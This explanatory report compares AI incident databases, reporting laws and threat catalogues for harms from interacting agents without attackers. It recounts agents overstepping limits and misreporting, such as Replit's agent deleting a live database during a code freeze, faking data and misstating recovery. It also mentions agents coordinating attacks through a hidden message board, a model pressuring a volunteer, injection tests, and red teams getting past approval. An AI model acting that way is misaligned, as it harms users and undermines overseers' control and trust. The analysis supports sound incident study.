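The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public reports, such as news articles and court filings, and groups those about the same event into one incident record. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database was partly modelled on CVE, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, and aims to make incidents like those it records less likely. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. They tell editors to include harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced".

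In ATLAS, five fields for Amazon's outage either stayed empty or could be filled only by inventing an attacker. If AI agents had done the jobs involved in the outage, an AIID editor could have filled in all the main fields.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AWS Agents Deleted Database's Addresses, Disrupting Online Services |
| Date | 19 October 2025 |
| Description | One agent applied an old plan, another deleted it, and services that relied on the database failed |
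| Developer and deployer | AWS |
| Harmed parties | AWS customers |
| Implicated systems | The Planner, the Enactors and DynamoDB |

An attacker, if there is one, goes in the deployer field, which covers anyone who operated or intentionally used the system.

The editor might still reject the case, because Atherton and McGregor don't treat an outage as an incident merely for being widespread. Whether or not there was an attack, someone has to document a serious consequence, such as an interruption of emergency care or a material financial loss.

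Editors treat an AI system as implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This resembles the earlier test for an attacker, except that editors imagine the incident without the AI system instead of without the malice. In the corridor, removing either robot would have prevented the blockage, so both are implicated.

The test works less well when many systems contribute to the same harm. If a hundred trading programs sell in a falling market, the crash would probably happen without any one of them, so none seems to be implicated. An editor could avoid this result by treating all hundred as one system. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system allows this, because it covers arrangements that can include several tools, people and workflows.

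### Other databases and definitions

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope, covering "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. In practice the repository is broader still. Agarwal and Nene (2025) object in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that it includes smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, although no AI application produced the smog.

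The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event, or a series of events, as an incident if it causes harm, even indirectly, because of how people developed or used one or more AI systems or because a system malfunctioned. This is the only one of the three definitions that explicitly allows for several systems. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, whereas Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of a system.

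The table compares the main fields. Those for AIAAIC are the ones that Agarwal and Nene found in September 2024.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of records | Public reports, reviewed by editors | Public sources and submissions | News articles, classified by language models |
| People and organisations | Developer, deployer, harmed parties | Developer, deployer | Affected groups |
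| Circumstances | Date, implicated systems | Date, country, sector, system, technology, purpose | Date, country, industry |
| Harm | In the description | Type | Type and severity |
| Events without actual harm | Near harms are incidents, other risks are "issues" | Potential harm can count | Hazards |

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common reporting form for governments and other organisations. The form has 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: title, description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's link to the incident, type of harm and severity. The OECD plans to accept such reports from the public but is still developing the process.

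### Classifying harm, cause and intent

The basic fields in the AI Incident Database (AIID) don't explain why an incident happened. For that, the database's *List of taxonomies* has three classification schemes, and their contributors are responsible for the content. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the schemes has covered the whole database.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a scheme for classifying AI harm. As the AI Incident Database presents it, the scheme's definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity that experienced harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also gives each type levels that distinguish harm that has occurred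 from harm that may occur.

GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) records what the system was for (such as recognising faces), which technology it used and which technical failure caused the incident. The person coding the incident marks each label as "known" or "potential" to separate findings from guesses. GMF would suit a face recognition system trained on unrepresentative photographs. It is less useful for the robots in the corridor, since neither had a technical failure of its own.

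The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies the causes of harm by entity, intent and timing. *Entity* records whether an AI system, a human or something else caused the harm. *Intent* records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the harm arose before or after deployment.

MIT also sorts risks by subject, with a separate category for multi-agent harms. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, subdomain 7.6, "Multi-agent risks", covers conflict and collusion that arise from agents' incentives, and problems that arise from the structure of a group of agents, such as cascades, selection pressures and new security vulnerabilities. The category therefore includes attacks as well as accidents. Its definition closely matches Hammond and colleagues' list but omits miscoordination.

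The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses an older version of this scheme. Its *MIT* page lists 23 subdomains instead of 24 and stops at 7.5, so users can't search for incidents under "Multi-agent risks". A program assigns incidents to subdomains, and it would probably have to put a clash between two agents under "Lack of capability or robustness", even if both agents were capable and robust.

Governments have also paid little attention to multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, for their coverage of each risk subdomain. Multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains that the fewest documents covered.

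### How the systems interacted

Suppose the two delivery robots were carrying medicines in a hospital and blocked each other, so a patient received a dose too late. An AIID editor would list both robots, both manufacturers, the hospital and the patient. The entries would be the same if one robot had rammed the other, because AIID has no field for how the systems affected each other. Its website shows which entities appear in the same incidents, but Atherton and McGregor warn readers not to infer a direct relationship from that.

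The editor can still explain the clash in the description, which usually runs to about 500 characters, and the full text of every source stays attached, so a reader who finds the record can learn what happened. But a researcher looking for every clash between two systems that were each working properly has to read the records one by one or guess the right search terms.

AIAAIC has no field for interaction between systems either, but the OECD's form does. Criterion 24 is an optional checkbox for incidents linked to the "interaction of multiple AI systems", with room for a short explanation. The form also has a mandatory question about the system's link to the incident, but the main answers don't fit the robots well. Perset and colleagues reserve "direct cause" for a malfunction or an erroneous output, and neither robot malfunctioned. They describe a "contributing factor" as secondary or supportive,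 so choosing it for both robots would record two secondary causes and no main one. The person reporting could instead choose "other" and write an explanation.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template with a field for each system's interactions with other systems, including ones that don't use AI. This field is optional too. The template's mandatory list of suspected causes includes data, the model, deployment and user behaviour, but not interactions between systems.

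### Whose intent?

MIT's causal scheme gives each incident one main entity and one intent. That is enough when the same labels fit everyone involved, but they may not fit every agent when the agents work for different people.

Suppose one shop owner tells a pricing agent to keep prices high and match any increase, hoping that the shop across the road will follow. The other owner asks their agent only for profit, and that agent learns to follow the first shop's prices. The code "human, intentional" fits the first shop and "AI, unintentional" fits the second, so a record with either code is wrong about one of them. A researcher who used these codes to separate deliberate harms from accidents could put the case in either group.

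The codes can mislead even when both owners asked only for profit. MIT counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The language-model agents in the pricing experiments wrote plans to avoid price wars, so they arguably expected high prices. A harm can therefore be coded as intentional even if nobody wanted to hurt the customers, so the code doesn't show whether there was an attacker.

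### Harm without an event

An AIID record needs a specific, traceable event or series of events. For claims about pricing, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to look for a bounded deployment with identifiable transactions or decisions. If a source offers only statistics, the case is classified as an issue, not an incident.

Under this rule, the study of German petrol stations would count as evidence of an issue rather than an incident. It found higher margins where all local competitors had adopted pricing software, but a margin is an average over many sales and doesn't identify a driver who overpaid on a particular day. If drivers sued and their lawyers produced the software's name, the dates and the receipts, the same price rises could be recorded as an incident, dated to the earliest documented harm even if the lawsuit came years later.

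The rule is reasonable, since without it any worrying statistic could become an incident. But it means that someone must investigate a slow harm before it enters the database, while a robot collision can be recorded as soon as someone witnesses it.

The other databases have similar difficulties. AIAAIC's definition requires a sudden event, although the repository also lists issues. The OECD's definition allows a series of events, but its list of harms doesn't mention overcharging. The list includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights but not breaches of competition law, so high prices would have to count as harm to property or communities. The OECD's monitor also depends on news coverage and adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A year-long price rise may therefore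 produce no article until a lawsuit, and the monitor may then record two or three events as the case proceeds.

### One failure or twenty?

A single incompatibility between agents can cause harm in many places. Suppose manufacturer A's hospital robots keep left, while B's and C's keep right. In one year, across different hospitals, A's robots block B's 12 times and C's 8 times, and each blockage delays a patient's medicine. A database could count 20 incidents (one for each blockage), two (one for each clashing pair of manufacturers) or one (the conflict between the rules).

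AIID classes some repeated events as *variants*, which are separate events with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* explains that the editors needed this category because some machine-learning systems produce so many incidents. The 12 blockages between robots A and B qualify as variants if the editor treats the pair as the system. The 8 blockages between A and C have the same cause and harm but involve only one robot from that pair, so the editor might call them related incidents instead.

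Atherton and McGregor also let editors record a coordinated campaign as one incident when it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. This covers a group of fraudsters who send a thousand fake videos, but not the robots' blockages, which had no common objective and which nobody coordinated. *The Agent Incident Registry* likewise gives a campaign one record, however many artifacts it leaves. If a database counts a whole campaign of attacks once but counts each accident separately, accidents will look more common relative to attacks than they would under a single rule.

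The OECD's monitor uses a language model to compare each new event with the ten most similar summaries and group those it classifies as related, so the count depends partly on how journalists described the blockages. Sidhu and colleagues treat incident counting as an unsolved problem, including how to count harm from one model across many deployments. When harm comes from interacting agents, it is unclear which model to attribute it to, because the fault lies in their combination.

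### What companies have to report

Reporting to these databases is voluntary, but some laws require companies to report certain events to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues compare three such laws as they stood in June 2026. Each sets a narrower reporting trigger instead of defining "incident" in general.

| Law | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A death or serious harm to health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
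| California's SB 53 | Access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without permission, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is injured; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as in California |

California's first trigger, which concerns a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), requires an intruder or a disobedient insider. An earlier version of the New York law set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

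Suppose the hospital patient dies even though both robots complied with every rule. Under the EU Act, compliance doesn't remove the duty to report. The Act covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads to a death, even indirectly, so neither robot has to be defective. Article 73 limits the reporting duty to high-risk systems and places it mainly on the provider, here the manufacturer. If the Act classes both robots as high-risk, each manufacturer would probably have to report within ten days.

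However, the definition refers to "an AI system", so each manufacturer would report on its own robot. Each might have only its own logs, and could truthfully write that its robot had kept to the correct side. The authority could then receive two accurate reports of the same death, neither of which explained it. Monitoring has a related problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, because signs of an incident can be spread across several organisations, none of which sees them all.

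Under the two American laws, probably nobody would have to report the death. The laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and the robots may not use one. Even if they did, nobody tampered with the model or lost control of it, the model deceived nobody, and a single death does not meet the laws' definition of a catastrophe.

If a nurse had cleared the corridor just in time, AIID could record the event as a near harm and the OECD's monitor could record it as a hazard, but the EU Act would not require a report because its definition doesn't include near misses. The Act might not require a report for an outage like Amazon's either, because it covers disruptions of critical infrastructure that are serious and irreversible, and engineers reversed most of Amazon's within a day. It could still require one if the outage had led to a death or serious damage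 to property.

None of the three laws would normally require a report about the pricing agents. Setting shop prices isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and a small overcharge on each purchase is far from catastrophic. The agents' owners could report the prices voluntarily, but they profit from them. Customers have a reason to complain, but they see only the price, not the two agents that set it.

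## How many recorded agent failures had no attacker

Incident databases accept accidents as well as attacks, so in principle they can be used to count failures that had no attacker. For AI agents, the most direct count comes from *The Agent Incident Registry*, which catalogues 487 failures and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Nearly half of its cases of actual harm had no attacker. It is unknown how many of those involved more than one agent.

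### What gets into the registry

Five researchers at the software company Anaconda built the catalogue. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability lists, security researchers' write-ups, news reports and court records. They found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates.

To qualify, an event must involve either generative AI, such as a language model, or a physical machine that acts on its own, such as a driverless car. It must also involve something specific to agents, such as the use of tools or authority that a user has delegated. The researchers left out deepfakes, disputes over training data, and cases where someone only talked a chatbot into saying something forbidden. Each record needs at least one source that they could retrieve and a quotation that supports the claim. The count excludes another 52 leads that failed this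 test.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all 487 records. The check may have caught mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people labeling the records independently would have agreed. The curator marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 records.

Record AIR-2025-0061 concerns Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent produced fake data and wrongly claimed the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, instead describes the loss as permanent.

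In the registry, Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several damaging commands without asking but was working on a task its user had given it. The harm counts as *realised* because a real company lost data. If a researcher had shown on a test account that the agent could do this, the harm would have counted only as *demonstrated*.

### Nearly half of the harm

The registry has four classes of record, based on how each event came to light.

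| Class | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no trigger from an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Safety failures make up 19% of all records (92 of 487) but 47% of those with realised harm (87 of 184). The first figure depends heavily on how much security researchers have published. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same small proportion involving realised harm, safety failures would make up only 12% of all records but still 46% of those with realised harm.

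That share depends on what counts as an agent. The registry's breakdowns imply that 44 of the 92 safety failures involved physical machines without generative AI, and 43 of those caused realised harm. A count limited to software agents would exclude all 44.

| Records included | With realised harm | Of these, no attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 184 | 87 | 47% |
| All except physical machines without generative AI | 141 | 44 | 31% |
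| Only generative systems that took the harmful or risky action themselves | 81 | 34 | 42% |

The last row leaves out cases where an AI system was only the target or where a person acted on its bad advice. By any of these counts, accidents make up a large part of the recorded harm.

None of the percentages is a failure rate. Calculating one would require the total number of tasks agents carried out in the same period, including successful ones. Eighty-seven harmful accidents would be a lot in 10,000 tasks but very few in 10 billion.

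Comparisons within the registry can mislead too. Among generative systems that acted themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% for assistants. This gap is not strong evidence against autonomy, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations by researchers, which rarely involve real harm whatever the system. An adjustment that gave each level of autonomy the same mix of record classes, using the full catalogue, produced figures of 45% and 42%.

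### Tests with an attacker in every case

*The Agent Incident Registry* also compares its records with InjecAgent, a 2024 test of how well agents resist hidden instructions. InjecAgent combines 17 tools an agent might use for its owner with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. The cases correspond to only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None corresponds to the registry's 92 safety failures, because every case has an attacker.

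An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 InjecAgent test cases and still delete a database during a code freeze. InjecAgent was designed to measure resistance to attacks, so accidents fall outside its purpose. One test also can't represent all the others. The comparison matters mainly to a company that treats a good score on such a test as proof that its agent is safe.

*The Agent Incident Registry* suggests testing for accidents by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, without adding any malicious text. For the Replit case, a tester could give an agent a routine repair job, access to a copy of a live database and an order to change nothing, then check what data remains. This would still test only one agent at a time.

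### The 36 records outside OWASP's list

The researchers matched 451 of the 487 records to at least one of OWASP's ten categories for agents and marked the other 36 as out of scope. Most of those 36 are failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI, and they are out of scope because OWASP's list covers software agents, not because they were accidents. A delivery robot that fails to see a kerb, for example, would be out of scope.

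Even if all 36 were safety failures, at least 56 of the 92 would still have an OWASP category. In the registry, for example, an agent that uses a permitted tool unsafely falls under tool misuse, with or without an attacker. So the lack of an attacker doesn't usually exclude a failure from OWASP's scheme, at least as these researchers apply it. But they assigned 175 of the 451 matches purely by rule, and most records have more than one category, so the matches don't measure how common each kind of failure is.

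### One agent or several?

Both single-agent and multi-agent failures occur with and without an attacker.

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Researchers showed that a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data | A hacking group divided an espionage campaign among Claude agents |
| **No attacker** | Replit's agent deleted a live database | Two booksellers' pricing programs drove a book's price past $23 million |

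The registry's safety failures had no attacker, but it isn't clear how many of them arose from interactions between agents. A record can list "multi-agent system" as one of 12 kinds of system, but *The Agent Incident Registry* doesn't report how many of the 92 do. Even that count would need checking, since a team of agents can fail because of one member's mistake. The OWASP category for cascades wouldn't isolate these failures either, because it also covers an error that a single agent carries from one session to the next.

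The entry rules also exclude some of the clearest examples, because the booksellers' programs, Amazon's Enactors and conventional pricing software at petrol stations are neither generative AI nor physical machines. A low count of attacker-free failures between agents would therefore partly reflect the registry's scope.

Most of the recent multi-agent incidents that made the news had no human attacker. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) discusses three prominent ones. The first, a hacking group's campaign, had human attackers. In the second, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and coordinated a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the third, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, and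 copies of the model coordinated through public code repositories.

No outsider triggered the last two, but the agents themselves were attackers. The registry's definition of a safety failure requires only that no adversary supplied the trigger, so an agent that attacks somebody on its own initiative could qualify. The 92 may therefore include some cases in which an agent arguably meant to do damage.

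*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent failure that may have had no attacker. A volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

### 695 incidents and no conflict between agents

That case is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues took from the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They kept incidents in which a deployed agent had failed someone who used or encountered it. They write that many of these involved no adversary or unsafe instruction and that the agent had misread an ordinary request, but they don't say how many.

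None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, so they include nothing like the two restaurant assistants or the rival pricing agents.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues studied failures between agents and people, so they would include a failure entirely among agents only if it affected a person. They searched for the names of agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title. A news story about two shops' high prices might contain none of these. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had skipped, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

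A second agent can also go unnoticed in a recorded incident. In one recorded case, an agent trying out a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist and couldn't restore that member's place. The other member might also have used an agent to join the list, but a reporter would have had little reason to ask.

The OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), an entry in its monitor, covers tests in which interactions between agents made errors worse. The monitor lists it as a hazard because the harm was only potential, so a count of incidents would leave it out.

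### What the MIT counts add

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker uses a language model to label about 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It labels about half of them "intentional". An older set of labels on the AI Incident Database's own website has 416 intentional incidents (42%), 560 unintentional and 12 others. The tracker's share may be higher partly because it includes newer incidents, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

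These figures cover all kinds of AI, and many of the intentional cases are frauds against people. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the tracker was making deepfake videos. The unintentional half is just as mixed, and it includes the Replit deletion, classified as a lack of capability or robustness. The split is therefore weak evidence of how often agents are attacked, and even weaker evidence of how often they clash.

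A count for multi-agent risks would be more useful, but the tracker's published summaries don't give one. MIT added that category only in April 2025, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), and the older labels don't include it. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses similar categories. Multi-agent risks are not among its six most frequent, the smallest of which accounts for about 6% of incidents, so they could account for anywhere from none to about 6%.

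The model has to assign each incident to a single category, so even an exact count would depend on how it chose between categories. In a ten-incident trial reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), several models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. But ten incidents are too few to show how well a model recognises a rare category.

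### Which failures come to light

Publishing a new attack can earn a security researcher a reward, a conference talk or a job, and software companies have established ways to receive such reports. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the catalogue's public website, warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." One independent security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm.

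Few people have similar reasons to report an accident. A company that finds one internally can repair the damage and say nothing. The Replit deletion became public because the customer complained. A driverless car crash is harder to hide, which may help explain why almost half of the registry's safety failures involve physical machines.

Harm spread thinly over many people is even less likely to be recorded. If two pricing agents add 50 cents to each of a million purchases, customers lose $500,000, but no single customer has much reason to investigate. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a talk on MIT's research, Thompson says that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Databases can miss much of even what the press covers. Wang and colleagues compared records with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six incidents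 in both.

These biases probably make attacker-free harm between agents look rarer than it is, though nobody can say by how much. Some have the opposite effect, because competent spies avoid publicity and successful data thefts may never be discovered.

The registry's researchers also have a commercial interest. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and the project's page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor. Such a company can gain from evidence that agents fail in ways existing tests miss. Readers can check individual records against the sources, but a planned correction process independent of the employer did not yet exist when the researchers froze the data.

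More companies may soon report their own failures. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed that participating companies disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. The proposal is for cyber incidents, so it might lead companies to report more cases like the deleted database, but probably not harms such as overpriced petrol.

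## Whether threat databases can be extended to cover these harms

If companies report more of their agents' accidents, defenders will need somewhere to look up remedies. Threat databases are the obvious place, because security teams already use them to plan tests and spending. Some accidents may not need new entries, since a good enough defence against attackers should also prevent those accidents.

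### Preparing for the worst

An attacker who can send a system the same inputs it receives in everyday operation can cause any failure that everyday operation causes. A system that withstands everything such an attacker could send will therefore also withstand those inputs when they arise by chance. Amazon's outage, for example, would have needed the same fix if an intruder had caused it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to groups of AI agents, explains that when attackers have compromised several machines, defenders typically assume that one very powerful adversary controls them all. A defence that withstands this adversary should also withstand several intruders who interfere with one another.

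An example in *CWE-362*, the entry for race conditions in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, illustrates the argument. In it, a bank account holds $100.

1. An attacker asks to transfer $80. The program reads the balance and works out that $20 will remain, but a busy server delays saving the new figure.
2. The attacker also asks to transfer $1. A second copy of the program reads the old balance of $100 and works out that $99 will remain.
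3. The first copy saves $20.
4. The second copy saves $99 over it.

The attacker has sent $81, but the balance has fallen by only $1. A couple who share an account could cost the bank the same $80 by paying two bills at the same moment. One remedy is a lock that makes the second transfer wait for the first to finish, so that the balance ends at $19 whether or not an attacker sent the requests.

MITRE also recommends running the program with as few privileges as possible, so that a successful attacker can't reach the rest of the system. This wouldn't prevent the couple's transfers, and a stricter password check wouldn't either, because the couple own the account.

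The worst-case argument therefore holds for defences that block the harmful sequence and fails for those that only keep intruders out or limit what they can reach. A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

harm per year = attacks × success rate + spontaneous failures

Suppose a company faces 200 attacks a year, of which 5% succeed, and its agents also cause harm 30 times a year by themselves.

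| Defence | From attacks | Spontaneous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Better authentication, which cuts the success rate to 1% | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Perfect authentication | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A lock that stops nine in ten harmful sequences | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Authentication affects only the harm from attacks, so even perfect authentication leaves three quarters of the total harm. A company with 300 successful attacks and three spontaneous failures a year could reasonably put authentication first. Nobody has published reliable figures on harms between agents, either from attacks or from spontaneous failures.

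Even when one defence would stop both attacks and accidents, a security team may never build it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe how defenders begin with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, why, and which threats are out of scope. Few people would gain anything by making two delivery robots block each other in a hospital corridor, so a sensible team would give that attack low priority, even though the robots could also block each other by accident.

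Some defences against attackers also make accidents more likely. A hospital might block messages between robots from different manufacturers so that a hijacked one can't mislead the rest. The block would also stop a robot from telling the others which side of the corridor it will take.

The difficulty with the pricing agents is that the shops control the defence. Each shop's security team works for an owner who profits from the higher prices, and customers have no say in what the team blocks. The worst-case argument still applies in principle, because an attacker who took over one shop's agent could use it to lead the other shop to raise its prices.

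### Weaknesses that need no attacker

A catalogue of weaknesses seems better suited to accidents than a catalogue of attacks. In CWE-362, MITRE distinguishes between interfering code that an attacker wrote and "trusted" code inside the product that an attacker can't modify. The Enactor that overtook the slower one was "trusted" code. A narrower entry under CWE-362, "Time-of-check Time-of-use", fits Amazon's flaw closely, because the slower Enactor relied on an outdated check.

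MITRE's advice on finding race conditions doesn't depend on an attacker either. MITRE suggests inserting delays between a program's steps to widen the interval in which something can go wrong. An engineer who added such delays to one Enactor while the others ran normally might have found the flaw before it caused an outage.

Another entry, MITRE's *CWE-435* ("Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities"), comes close to describing the robots in the corridor. It covers two entities that each behave correctly alone but produce incorrect behaviour when combined in a larger system. MITRE also calls this an "interaction error", a term it reserves for products that follow their specifications.

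The entry has existed since 2006, but hardly anyone seems to use it. An independent index page, also called *CWE-435*, lists only four published vulnerabilities under it. MITRE discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities there because the entry is so abstract, and prefers narrower entries where they fit. It also says such weaknesses appear to be under-studied. A clash between two companies' products may never receive a vulnerability number, since neither product is faulty by itself.

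One of the narrower entries is Interpretation Conflict. MITRE's page *Interpretation Conflict*, in its separate catalogue of defences, describes product A taking the wrong action because product B handles inputs or steps differently. That also describes the robots well, but the page lists no defensive technique. Neither does the catalogue's page on the broader weakness, *Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities*. By contrast, programmers who look up race conditions find a long list of remedies.

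CWE still partly assumes an attacker. Its impact field describes what happens "if an adversary succeeds in exploiting this weakness". MITRE rates the likelihood that someone will exploit a race condition as medium, but has no matching rating for how often one causes harm by accident. A team that uses these ratings to decide what to repair first is still basing its decision on what attackers might do.

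One practical reason to add accidents to an existing catalogue anyway is that busy security teams, whose software already imports ATLAS, may never open a second one. This is plausible, but CWE-435 suggests that entries in a familiar catalogue also need to be specific enough to act on.

### Agents as insiders

Companies already protect themselves against employees who might misuse their legitimate access. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive proposed extending this approach to AI in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies should give the most capable models separate identities, limit their privileges, log their actions and contain them. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it is not malicious, so the proposal covers accidents too.

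Several of Nadella's seven principles would help with harms between benign agents. He wants tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, which would let an investigator reconstruct a clash without relying on the agents' accounts. He also wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including edge cases and changes, and to share what they learn from failures.

But the analogy encourages people to look for a suspect. If two honest employees each order the winter's heating oil, the company wastes money and needs a better way of dividing up the work, but nobody would call it an insider threat. Likewise, both robots had permission to use the corridor, both Enactors to change the address book, and both pricing agents to set prices, so an investigator who checked each agent's identity, privileges and actions separately would clear them all.

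Reports can also leave out the mistakes. Constantin (2026) gives both of Nadella's reasons for wanting an emergency brake, but the headline, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, mentions only compromise. Nadella also writes that companies must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start. Someone who assumes a stuck robot is compromised will probably replace it, and if the new one comes from the same manufacturer, it will get stuck too.

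The emergency brake is useful when one agent is doing damage, but it can cause trouble when several agents depend on one another's timing. If an engineer had paused the slow Enactor just after it checked its plan and resumed it an hour later, the check would have been out of date, just as it was after the accidental delay. A safe brake would have to make the Enactor repeat the check before continuing.

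Model diversity, another of the principles, can also backfire. If half of a hospital's robots keep left and half keep right, about half of all head-on meetings end in a blockage, whereas none do if all the robots keep left. Nadella wants no model to be the only support for an important outcome or to check its own work. A hospital could satisfy that by having a different model check the robots' routes, without mixing robots that follow different passing rules.

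### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft also published a broader catalogue of agent failures in April 2025. Its red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults, listed 27 failure modes in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system can fail and what would follow. They class 16 of the failures as security and 11 as safety.

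According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), a security failure is a loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society. Both definitions depend on a failure's effects, regardless of its cause. If AI agents had caused Amazon's outage, it would count as a security failure even without an attacker, because the database became unavailable. The overpriced goods would probably count as a safety failure.

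The format doesn't require an attacker either. Each new failure mode has a description, its impact and effects, the kinds of system in which it is likely, and a sample scenario. Two of the 16 security failures have scenarios with no malicious person. In one, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. The other involves several agents, which pass classified data to one another and lose the label that marks it as classified. The system then shows the data to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

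Most of the list covers more conventional failures. Bryan and colleagues class six of the security failures as unique to agents, and a threat actor starts all six. The safety failures they consider unique to agents include a scheduling system that favours American staff and a database agent that deletes old entries to make room for new ones. Neither failure needs a second agent. No failure mode on the list covers two agents that each work properly but have incompatible rules, or two rival agents that keep prices high.

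The second version of Microsoft's taxonomy, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), adds seven failure modes, all of which concern attacks or information that would help an attacker. If the original 27 remain, safety failures have fallen from 41% of the list to 32%. Microsoft based the additions on a year of red-team work, which will mostly find attacks, so they don't show that accidents are rare or unimportant.

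The red team's findings are still useful for accidents. Testers often got past human approval with a series of steps that each looked harmless, although the combined result clearly needed review. Benign agents could produce such a series by chance, for instance when one agent raises a spending limit and another spends up to it. Microsoft now recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage, whatever the agent's reason.

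### Other attempts

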